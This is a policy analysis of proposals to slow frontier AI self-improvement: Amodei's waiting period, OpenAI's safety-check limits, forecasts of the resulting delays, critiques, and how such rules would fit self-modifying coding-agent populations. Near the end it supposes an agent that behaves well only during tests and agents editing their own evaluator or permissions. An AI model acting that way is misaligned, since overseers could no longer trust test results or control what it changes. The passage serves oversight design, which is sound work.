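In late November, the heads of two leading companies proposed stronger rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined US legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He distinguishes routine uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data, from "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. The limit would put a waiting period between the two. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

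Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, but it can still use it for safety research. The wait could become longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

A waiting period gives people time to find problems, but unless somebody intervenes, the company can start using the model when the period ends without needing approval. Amodei's wider proposal would partly fill this gap by requiring risk assessments and letting the government block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, but the company could still go ahead if nobody blocked it.

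Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety grows. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI hasn't settled where the first limit would be or how a developer would pass it.

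OpenAI would measure capability using perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight, and lower is better. The other tests matter for self-modifying agents because changes to an agent's code or tools don't affect the model's perplexity. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents became much better at coding without any change in this measure.

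### How much the proposals would slow progress

Forecasters have estimated the effect of Amodei's proposals using a computer model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how quickly AI might advance. The first two rows of the table come from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written by a member of the group, and the last row comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

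| Milestone | Delay from a wait of 60 days or more | Delay from a 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| full automation of AI research | about 2 months | about 2 weeks |
| automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 3.5 to 5 months | about 4 weeks |
| superintelligence | 126 days | 37 days |

Lifland's figures in the middle column are for a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Gould and Bostock's is for 60 days. The delay can be longer than a single wait because each new generation has to wait again. But it is much shorter than all the waits combined, because researchers keep working with the previous generation, which is only slightly less capable. The estimates agree fairly well, but they rely on the same model of AI progress, so they don't independently confirm each other. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait also assume that every incremental improvement has to wait, which is more than Amodei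 proposed.

Anthropic has delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" and reports that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work. Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the true figure may be slightly higher. Both could be right, because six weeks is a long time for a company competing for customers, but research on better methods continues during the delay. Lifland's figure also excludes any benefit from the extra safety work.

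The critics who want more disagree with Amodei mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland expects that reducing the risks that far would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China, and therefore wants a pause followed by an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate and assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits would delay progress by at most 84 days, and only if all work stopped during them.

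David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the opposite criticism and called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is reasonable in one respect, since a rule that slows every frontier company equally would help Anthropic stay near the top. Large companies can also afford mandatory audits more easily than small ones.

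Other parts of the plan fit Sacks's charge less well. The waiting period would apply only to frontier models, so it wouldn't burden most small companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, approvingly quotes Amodei as writing that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that complying with a federal law shouldn't protect companies from liability. A company trying to write easy rules for itself would probably have asked for the opposite. A law could serve Anthropic's interests and still make AI safer, so the charge is a reason to examine the details but isn't evidence that a waiting period wouldn't work.

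### Applying these rules to thousands of small changes

Most of these company rules and proposals cover new models or the overall pace of research. They suit one kind of change in a self-modifying population very well, which is replacing the language model that all its agents use. Such replacements are rare and can change every agent at once. For example, Zhang and colleagues' best coding agent improved when given a newer model, without evolving any further.

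Amodei's waiting period is harder to apply to changes in code, prompts, memory and tools. It wouldn't begin when an agent wrote itself a better tool, because nobody would have trained a new model. While a new model waited, the population could keep evolving with the old one. If the wait applied to every new version of an agent, it would practically end the search. With 14 days between each parent and child, a lineage of ten changes would take 140 days, about ten times as long as the Darwin Gödel Machine's whole run.

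A threshold based on large improvements would also miss gains that build up in small steps, if it compared each version only with its parent. A rule could instead require review of any version more than 10% better than the last one a person reviewed. If each change improved the agents by 1%, the tenth change would trigger a review, and 100 changes would lead to ten reviews. That workload would be manageable, and reviewers might well be more careful than Claude Code's users, who approve nearly every prompt.

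The plans in EU and US law are a better starting point, because they were designed for products that change repeatedly. For a population of coding agents, a plan might let agents edit their prompts, tools and workflow, but not the evaluator, their permissions or the rule for choosing parents. Each version would have to do at least as well as the last human-approved version on a fixed set of safety tests. A person would review any change outside the plan. If 2% of 1,000 changes fell outside it and each took two hours to review, one person could review them all in a 40-hour week.

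Such a plan would have to be broader than the ones regulators are used to. The FDA expects a manufacturer to describe specific changes in advance, but developers use open-ended search to find changes they can't describe in advance. Developers could instead specify what must stay the same. This is easy for a permission file but much harder for an agent's willingness to accept correction, because an agent that behaved well only during tests would still satisfy the plan.

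Someone outside the company would also need the authority to approve the plan and check that the company followed it. Amodei's proposed legislation could provide part of this, since it would require independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. They could inspect a population while it was still evolving, before any of its agents reached a customer.
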